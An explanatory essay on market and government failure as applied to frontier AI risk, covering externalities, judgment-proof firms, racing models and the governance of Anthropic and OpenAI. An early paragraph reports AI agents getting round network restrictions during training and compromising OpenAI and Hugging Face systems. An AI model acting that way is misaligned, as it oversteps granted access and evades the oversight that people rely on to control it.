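# Market failure, government failure and who should hold frontier AI risk

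## What do market failure and government failure mean for frontier AI?

Market failure and government failure are economic terms for two ways a society can end up worse off than it needs to be. In a market failure, private decisions that each make sense for the person or firm making them add up to a bad result for society. In a government failure, public decisions produce the bad result, because voters, politicians and officials lack knowledge or have reasons of their own to choose badly. Economists developed both ideas by studying ordinary subjects such as factory smoke, lighthouses and tariffs. Applied to the most capable AI systems, the ideas give reasons to be wary both of leaving those systems to competing companies and of handing them to the state.

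### Frontier AI and the harms people fear

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and producing images. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models available to the public, and most of their rivals are American or Chinese. Few organisations can afford to compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, the largest training runs will cost more than one billion dollars by 2027.

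Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or collapse of vital systems. One fear is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Another fear is loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. Either could lead to attacks on vital systems, such as power grids and hospitals.

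A small loss of control has already happened. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and testing, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. This was far from a catastrophe, and nobody can determine the probability of the worst outcomes from past data. Some people close to the work still think it is high. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, put the probability of AI killing all humans within a decade at above ten per cent.

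### Four powers

The question of who should "hold" this risk covers several powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that different parties now hold these powers, with no structure connecting them. Paying for harm belongs on the list too, since a party that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. In what follows, a custodian is whoever decides whether to build and release a dangerous system, monitors it, and can stop it. The custodian may not be the party that pays for harm.

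Companies mostly hold the power to build and release frontier AI systems. States influence this indirectly by controlling the inputs. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites American export controls on advanced chips, which limit who can develop frontier systems. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips.

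Monitoring depends on information, and developers have most of it. They know which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. It is less clear who has the authority to stop a system. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, meaning that somebody could halt the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide on a halt. Technical control is of little use if nobody has the authority to use it while a halt would still help.

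A company can pay damages only up to the value of what it owns. When the harm exceeds that, economists and lawyers call the company judgment-proof. A court can still award damages, but the victims or the taxpayer bear whatever the company can't pay. This is unlikely for most products, but it is the normal case when the harm is catastrophic.

### The range of custodians

The candidate arrangements range from an unaccountable firm to a government-run project. The table shows, in simplified form, who holds each of the four powers under each arrangement.

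| Custodian | Decides to build and release | Monitors | Can stop the system | Pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated firm | The firm | The firm | The firm | Mostly the victims |
| Firm under liability or regulation | The firm, within legal limits | The firm and a public agency | The firm, an agency or a court | The firm, up to what it owns |
| Firm supervised by licensed private bodies | The firm, subject to the private body's rules | Private auditors, insurers or regulators | The private body, if its licence grants that power | The firm and any insurer, up to the policy limit |
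| Partly state-owned firm | The board, with the state as shareholder | The board | The board, or the state if it has enough votes | The firm, so the public shares the loss |
| State project | The government | The government | The government | Taxpayers, if the state accepts liability |

An unregulated firm may still follow a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But the firm writes the policy itself and can change it. Liability makes the firm pay for damage after it happens, while regulation forbids or requires certain conduct beforehand.

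Licensed private supervision is less familiar. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which government-licensed private regulators compete to sell their services to the firms they oversee. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat this as one possible framework for insurance, auditing and similar tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours mostly private auditors working under public oversight. It argues against relying mainly on government auditors because the systems change fast and demand deep specialist skill, and against purely private ones because audits could become "compliance theater". For insurance, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It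 concludes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless lawmakers make cover compulsory.

A bill in the US Congress proposes part public ownership of large AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would levy a one-time tax on these companies, based on their stock, to start a public fund (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). The stake would give the public a share of the gains, but any power to stop a release would depend on the votes attached to the shares.

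The state project is at the far end. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges possible Western projects by whether they would be legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful, among other tests. It finds national projects weakest on peace, because other states may fear that the owner would use advanced AI against them. It puts forward a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, which falls somewhere between the last two rows of the table.

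### Smoke, taxes and public goods

The standard account of market failure goes back to *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), in which the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou compared two returns on an investment. The private net product is what the investor gets back. The social net product is what the investment yields to everyone, minus any damage to others. Self-interest steers money to where it benefits society most, but only when the two products are equal.

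Pigou wrote that factory smoke in large towns inflicted a "heavy uncharged loss" through damaged buildings and vegetables, laundry bills and extra lighting. He listed smoke prevention among the useful things people do too little of, because an owner who spends money on it mostly benefits neighbours who don't pay for it. Similarly, a developer that spends money on AI safety mostly benefits people who don't pay for it.

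Economists now call such side effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. To internalise a cost is to bear it, or to act as if one bore it. Pigou proposed "bounties and taxes", which are payments for useful side effects and charges on harmful ones, though the taxes he cited were on drink and petrol, not smoke. Suppose a factory earns £10 on each extra tonne of goods, and the smoke from that tonne costs the neighbours £15. The owner gains by producing it, but society loses £5. If the government charges the owner £15 a tonne for the smoke, the owner will either stop producing the extra goods or, if a filter costs less than £10 a tonne, fit one to avoid the charge and keep producing. To set the charge, the government needs to know the size of the harm but nothing about filters.

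Nobody knows the size of the harm from frontier AI. Faivre and Cen work through the electricity and water that data centres use, which utilities already meter. A catastrophe that has never happened can't be metered, so an official setting the charge would have to guess its probability. The best-known alternative doesn't help much either. Ronald Coase showed in 1960, as Econlib's *Arthur Cecil Pigou* summarises it, that taxes are unnecessary if the people who cause an externality can easily bargain with the people it affects, but they can't do that when it affects everyone alive.

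A formula that Tomei and colleagues use for the value of an AI investment makes the omission visible:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the company's expected return, σ(X) is how widely that return might vary, and λ is how strongly the company dislikes such variation. The return is private, so it excludes harm to outsiders unless somebody includes it. A very cautious company, with a high λ, will therefore protect itself against swings in its own finances, but the formula gives it no reason to count deaths that would never affect those finances.

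Safety can also be a public good, meaning that it is non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). Economists use the term regardless of who supplies the good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only Bob pays, he loses 50 while Sally listens free and gains 100. Bob does better by not paying whatever Sally does, and the same holds for Sally. So neither pays, and this free-rider problem leaves them without a station, even though both would gain by splitting the cost.

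Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply this reasoning to AI. A company that makes AI safer bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little and rely on others' efforts. States can do the same. The paper takes an exception from the economist Mancur Olson, that an actor with enough at stake may provide a public good whatever others do. A great power might therefore pay for a good deal of AI safety on its own, although Blomquist and colleagues add that uncoordinated moves by great powers could also speed up a race between them.

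### How the International AI Safety Report describes market failure

In an official document available to governments since February 2026, Bengio and colleagues sort the obstacles to managing AI risk into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and outsiders lack, market failures, and weaknesses in how institutions are designed and coordinated.

The paper begins its discussion of market failures with externalities. When harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, private actors have less incentive to invest in preventing it. The paper's example is AI that helps people make intimate images of someone without consent, where the harm falls on the victim and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Competition further weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.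 Liability law may not correct the problem, since it is hard to tie a harm to one design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the builder of an application, the business that deploys it and the user.

All this is a claim about incentives, and Bengio and colleagues word it cautiously, saying that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between the interests of companies and those of society. They do not measure how far companies underspend. They treat governments differently, describing legislatures as slow and public bodies as short of technical skill but saying little about the motives of politicians and officials. The exception is rivalry between countries, where a government may hold back safety measures if it thinks others are not adopting them. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure, although the actors are states.

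### The same people in politics

Public choice theory is the study of politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own ends, as buyers and sellers do. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the field its best-known statement in 1962. Their premise was that people do not change their motives when they enter politics. They saw no reason to assume, as scholars long had, that the same person would seek private gain as a merchant but the common good as a voter or minister.

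The premise is milder than it may sound. People's own ends can include religious or charitable ones, and Buchanan and Tullock expected the assumption to fit politics less well than markets. It also has a purely methodological defence. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a later chapter in the same tradition, argues that the same model of behaviour should apply under different institutions, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants two models. With two models, comparing a company with a ministry would partly mean comparing two assumptions about human nature.

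Several kinds of government failure follow from the premise. Rent-seeking is trying to gain income through political favour instead of by producing something. Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve an organised interest, often the industry it oversees. Politicians may also have short horizons, since a minister who delays a popular AI model takes the blame at once but wins no votes for preventing a disaster.

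Moving a dangerous activity into public hands does not eliminate externalities either. It "changes the form of the externality relationship," as Buchanan puts it in a passage that DBx (2017) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek. The risks of a national AI project, for example, would fall partly on foreigners, who have no vote in the country that runs it.

### Predicting conduct and recommending a custodian

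Theories of market failure and government failure can be used to predict conduct or to recommend who should hold a risk, and arguments about AI often slide from one use to the other. The theories can be used to predict, for instance, that competing firms will neglect harm to outsiders, or that an agency will come to favour the industry it regulates. Such predictions are not enough to support a recommendation. Even if firms do neglect catastrophic risk, as Pigou's reasoning implies, a ministry would not necessarily handle it better, nor would firms necessarily be safer without agencies if those agencies are prone to capture. Both predictions can be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

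The founders on each side knew this, perhaps better than some of their followers. For Pigou, a divergence between private and social returns made only a "prima facie case" for public intervention, because authorities are also prone to ignorance, sectional pressure and corruption, and elected bodies to views "bounded by the next election". Pigou thought that commissions of experts with long terms of office could largely avoid these faults, a prediction about conduct that can be tested. The foreword to Buchanan's *Demand and Supply of Public Goods*, on the Econlib website, stresses that public choice scholars never denied the logic of market failure. They asked that politics be put to the same test. The introduction to Tullock's *The Economics of Politics* also leaves room for policy advice, provided it starts from "politics as it is".

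Someone can accept that governments fail and still want them to act. According to Econlib, most economists still prefer corrective taxes to government-imposed standards for dealing with pollution, and a tax is a public intervention too. The right custodian may also differ from one power to the next. Someone could consistently leave building AI to companies, give monitoring to licensed auditors, and reserve the authority to stop for the state. Rejecting a real custodian because it falls short of an ideal one, without asking how the real alternative would do, is what economists call the nirvana fallacy.

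## Why would a competing firm count too little of the harm it could cause?

A firm that releases a dangerous model keeps whatever the release earns but cannot lose more than the firm is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. Society's expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $100 billion. The firm's expected loss is 0.1 per cent of its own value, or $1 billion. If the release earns $5 billion, the firm gains $4 billion on average, even though society as a whole loses about $95 billion on average.

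The $95 billion figure includes only the firm's earnings as a benefit. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, so the true loss would be smaller. Society would break even if the model were worth twenty times what the firm earned from it, which is possible for a very useful technology. But the firm would go ahead either way, because neither the extra benefit nor the extra harm appears in its accounts.

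The same arithmetic applies to precautions. Suppose more testing would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of disaster. The tests would save society an expected $50 billion but save the firm only $500 million, so a firm that looks only at its own finances will skip them. Its managers can make this choice, which is terrible for everyone else, without being reckless or misinformed about the probability of disaster.

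### What a firm can't pay

Courts can't close this gap when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings $100,000 in damages exactly like one that brings $30,000. Likewise, in Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

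Let x be the cost of precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)·H is as small as possible. A risk-neutral firm that must pay whenever it causes harm, but whose assets A are smaller than H, will instead minimise x + p(x)·A. In the trillion-dollar example, A is a hundredth of H, so the firm puts a hundredth of the proper value on any reduction in the chance of disaster. Shavell shows that a firm with low enough assets takes no precautions at all.

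The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell shows that some firms will then take proper care to avoid liability, even though they could not pay for the full harm. This depends on courts knowing what proper care is, which is hard with a technology that changes every few months. The rule also lets careful firms do too much of a dangerous activity, because they pay nothing for the accidents that still happen.

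Firms may not fix the problem by buying insurance, either. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability, but doubts that the effect is the main problem with frontier AI. It considers a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that, though on 2025 figures several start-ups could not. The paper also guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This argument is reasonable for accidents of that size, but a catastrophe could cost thousands of times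 more, which no company could pay.

If a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no court to award damages and nobody to collect them. The firm would still lose its own value, because its customers and shareholders would be gone, so its expected loss in the example is still $1 billion. But its incentive to be careful is weaker. A careful firm can avoid damages, because a court makes only the firm at fault pay, but being careful can't protect it from an extinction that a rival causes.

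### Safety research that rivals can copy

A firm may also spend too little on safety research because its rivals can copy the results (the free-rider problem). Suppose a new safety technique would cost $3 billion to develop and would be worth $1 billion to each of five firms. Together they would gain a net $2 billion, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose $2 billion, so each may wait for another to develop it and then copy it.

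*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives two reasons to expect too little investment in AI safety research. Knowledge leaks to competitors more easily than physical assets do, and exploratory research requires a firm to spend heavily before it knows whether the work will succeed. The shortfall is more likely in work on entirely new ways of building AI that would be safe by design than in small improvements to established training methods, which firms make anyway.

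Some safety work is profitable. A chatbot that invents facts is hard to sell to a bank, so a firm that fixes this wins customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition can increase safety spending. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. The risks Tsoy considers include toxic output, misinformation and malicious use, and customers notice at least some of these.

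Customers can't easily notice that a company has reduced a tiny chance of catastrophe, and they have little reason to pay extra for the reduction when most of the benefit goes to other people. A survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues suggests that safety is neglected, since 70 per cent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research also included work on biased AI, about the same share wanted it prioritised more, but fewer wanted it prioritised "much more". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* infers from this difference that the neglect is worst for catastrophic risks. However, the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' spending.

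### Trading safety for speed

Even a firm that knows how to make its AI safer may lose the lead by taking the time to do it. The best-known model of this choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

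A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

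Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway. With n evenly matched teams that is one race in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain falls to the level of the cost, at

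s = μ / (e·n)

or they choose full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams lowers s, because each team is then less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by gambling. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the chances of disaster are:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

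Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts back on safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. Adding teams generally increases the danger, but it reduces the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take bigger risks.

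This model does not include harm to people outside the race. In a disaster, a team loses only its own prize, so the teams would choose the same safety levels whether the disaster killed ten people or ten million.

### How the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster, however large, won't make racers slow down if they would all share the loss. Tan's model has two players, both states, but Tan expects the result to hold with more players, including companies. The leader is whoever deploys a very powerful AI first, and the follower is the other player. V is the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, I the cost of deploying it, S the follower's share of the prize, and D the loss to each player from a catastrophe.

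The leader receives its share of the prize if the AI is safe, suffers the catastrophe if it isn't, and pays the cost of deployment in both cases:

L = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

The follower pays nothing to deploy and gets the smaller share, but suffers the same catastrophe:

F = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

A player prefers to lead when L is greater than F. The term (1 − π)·D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison, and leading is better whenever

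V > I / [(1 − 2S)·π]

This condition does not include the size of the catastrophe. With I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 20, the players will race to deploy once the prize exceeds 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If the prize is worth 3, the leader's expected payoff is 2.4 − 4 − 1 = −2.6, while the follower's is −4. Each player would therefore rather deploy than have the other do it, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

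If the leader compared deploying with nobody deploying, it would deploy only when L was above zero. A planner acting for both players would add the two payoffs and so count D twice. The table shows how large the prize must be in each case, with S = 0.

| The prize must exceed this for deployment to be | Formula | D = 20 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than letting the rival deploy | I / π | 1.25 | 1.25 |
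| Worth more than it costs the deployer | [I + (1 − π)·D] / π | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| Worth more than it costs both players | [I + 2(1 − π)·D] / π | 11.25 | 21.25 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because players inside it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. When D doubles, the width of this region (the second threshold minus the first) grows from 5 to 10. Tan's paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would give −5 and −10, but it correctly concludes that a worse catastrophe makes more deployments irrational without preventing any of them.

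Even the planner counts only the two players' losses. If a catastrophe also harmed billions of other people, the prize would have to be far larger than 11.25 to justify the risk, unless those people shared in the benefits. Tan proposes making the leader liable for unsafe deployment and guaranteeing the follower part of the prize.

### When waiting makes a difference

D cancels only because Tan assumes that waiting does nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. If one player holds back, the other deploys, with the same 20 per cent chance of disaster. To see how much depends on this, let r be the chance of catastrophe if a player waits. With S = 0, waiting is worth −r·D, and deploying is better only when

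V > [I + (1 − π − r)·D] / π

If r is 0.2, the threshold is 1.25, as before. If there is an even chance that the rival will hold back too, r falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 3.75, or to 6.25 if D doubles. If waiting removes the danger entirely, the threshold is 6.25, or 11.25 if D doubles. These are the same figures as for a deployer who weighs the full risk to itself. So the size of the catastrophe restrains a player who can reduce the chance of it by waiting. A player who thinks its rival is more dangerous than itself has the opposite incentive, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If r is 0.25, the threshold falls to zero.

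Whether waiting helps depends on how close the rival is and how it will respond. Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where not attacking can keep the peace. But Tan also accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far behind would weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way again. In Tan's model, the chance of safety also rises with the time spent on research. The cancellation therefore fits a final sprint between two evenly matched rivals much better than it fits years of development.

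In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a longer contest in which firms can respond to each other. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and either can pause and start again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

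The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as an equivalent constant rate of disaster. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, their formulas give cut-off points of 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms race. Above 1, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Both firms can instead settle into advancing no faster than safety allows, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

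When the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced, a small difference but enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

Greater danger can thus restrain competing firms, provided they can see each other slow down and respond in time. But this model varies only how likely a disaster is, and a firm stands to lose only its own future profit, so the restraint does not show that firms count the harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any wider losses into account.

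Information also has the opposite effect here from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting and pacing harder to sustain. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and can't react afterwards. AI companies release models several times a year and watch each other closely, so the newer model is probably the better guide to most of the race, though perhaps not to the end of it.

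Trust matters too, as Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, or strongly suspect that it never will, both may keep going until disaster is certain. Industry leaders describe a similar position. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are weak evidence that a firm would stop, since one that intended to race regardless could say the same.

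*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up three companies' progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the companies would destroy what all three stand to gain, but each counts only its own share of that loss. The paper estimates that they would take 18 months if they raced, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

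Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that pace. So the numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast. They are more useful for separating two causes of the race: the contest for commercial leadership and each company's neglect of its rivals' losses. The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, and the neglected losses account for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent. These shares are averages, because the split depends on which cause Gan removes first.

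In Gan's model, each company races harder when it has more competitors. A single company that slows down achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Copying discourages safety research, but it can also slow the race. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

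The common rule maximises only the three companies' own payoffs, leaving out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else. On Gan's assumptions, companies that cared only about themselves would still choose to take almost four times as long if each could be sure the others would too.

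## How far do profit, mission, reputation and staff correct a firm's incentives?

In the trillion-dollar example, the firm bears only 1 per cent of an expected $100 billion in harm. It would turn down the $5 billion release only if it acted as if it bore more than 5 per cent. Several forces push real firms to give that harm more weight. Customers leave, victims sue, some founders care about more than money, the law can tie a company to a mission, and employees can refuse to take part.

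Managers would close the gap of 4 percentage points, and refuse the untested release, if they gave each dollar of other people's losses about four cents' weight. Slightly less concern would still change what the firm does, because once it acts on more than 4 per cent of the harm, it gains by paying for the $2 billion tests that halve the danger. It would then release the tested model, unless its share was above 6 per cent. The share needed to prevent an untested release rises with the money at stake. If the release earned $20 billion, the firm would have to act on a fifth of the harm before it refused to release the model untested.

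### Customers, courts and regulators

For ordinary harm, the profit motive does much of the work. Suppose a faulty chatbot does $1 billion of damage, spread over many users, and courts and lost sales make the firm pay for half of it. The firm then bears 50 per cent of the harm, ten times what the example requires. As a rough rule,

share borne = q × (the smaller of A and H) / H

where q is the fraction of the harm that victims can trace to the firm and make it pay for, A is the firm's assets and H is the harm. When H is $1 billion and A is $1 trillion, only q matters. When H is $100 trillion, the share can't exceed 1 per cent, even if everyone knows who was to blame.

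The same ceiling applies to reputation. Lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation all come out of the same $1 trillion, so they shouldn't be added up as separate penalties, and the original 1 per cent already assumes that the firm loses everything. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock grant that AI companies have strong incentives to avoid failures that would ruin their reputations or bring on regulation, but argue that markets handle the largest risks poorly. They offer no data on this, but the arithmetic supports their argument.

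Customers and investors also find it hard to punish a firm for risking a rare harm before the harm occurs. A firm that skips the tests will get through its release without a disaster 999 times in 1,000. Until a disaster happens, it looks as safe as its careful rival and makes more money.

OpenAI has faced legal pressure over harm to individual users. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

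A firm's fear of small accidents can lead it to guard against large ones if the same precautions prevent both. In the example, the tests save the firm $500 million by making catastrophe less likely. If they also saved it $1.5 billion by preventing everyday failures, it would run them for profit alone. Near misses can have a similar effect. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under a new legal structure, reports that California's attorney general began an investigation after OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

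Such inquiries hurt a firm while it can still pay. They deter less if regulators respond by restraining the whole industry, because careful rivals then share the burden. Tan doubts that even a limited disaster would slow the race, since firms would still expect the winner to take nearly everything. Some everyday precautions also have little to do with catastrophe, since a chatbot that never invents a fact could still help someone make a pathogen.

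### Anthropic's trust

People with a mission may care about harm that would never appear in the firm's accounts. But they can only correct the firm's incentives if they are in charge and free to act when caution would cost $5 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used legal structures to try to ensure this.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a stated public purpose as well as to making money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a public sale of shares, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its own purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors legal cover to sacrifice profit but doesn't specify how much. A board could give outsiders' losses a weight of 2 per cent or 50 per cent and claim in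 either case to have balanced the interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, which excludes most of the people a catastrophe would hurt.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to strengthen the commitment, and it describes the Trust as an independent body of five members with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. They also get advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

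A trustee with no shares gains nothing from the $5 billion release. But the trustees' main power is to choose directors, which is a slow way to stop a model that is ready for release. The law professor Kevin Frazier said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on such decisions.

The trustees' majority is also less secure than it sounds. Anthropic announced in 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board. But by October one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, as the pseudonymous loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

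Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, its seven founders have held 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Many of the people who could do so therefore have a great deal of money in the company.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

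OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. When it later set up a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control of the business and could dismiss the chief executive.

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

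The table compares the arrangements.

| | OpenAI before October 2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's own board | The Foundation | The Trust chooses four of seven; shareholders, led by the founders, choose three |
| What directors must weigh on safety | The mission | The mission only | Shareholders' returns, people affected and the mission |
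| Who can stop a release | The nonprofit's board, through its control of the business | The chief executive or the Foundation's safety committee | Not clear from the share prospectus |

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is stricter on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance. On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Taken literally, this rule would require directors to ignore the $5 billion and count the expected harm in full. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, welcomed the mission-only rule as a "critical foundational requirement".

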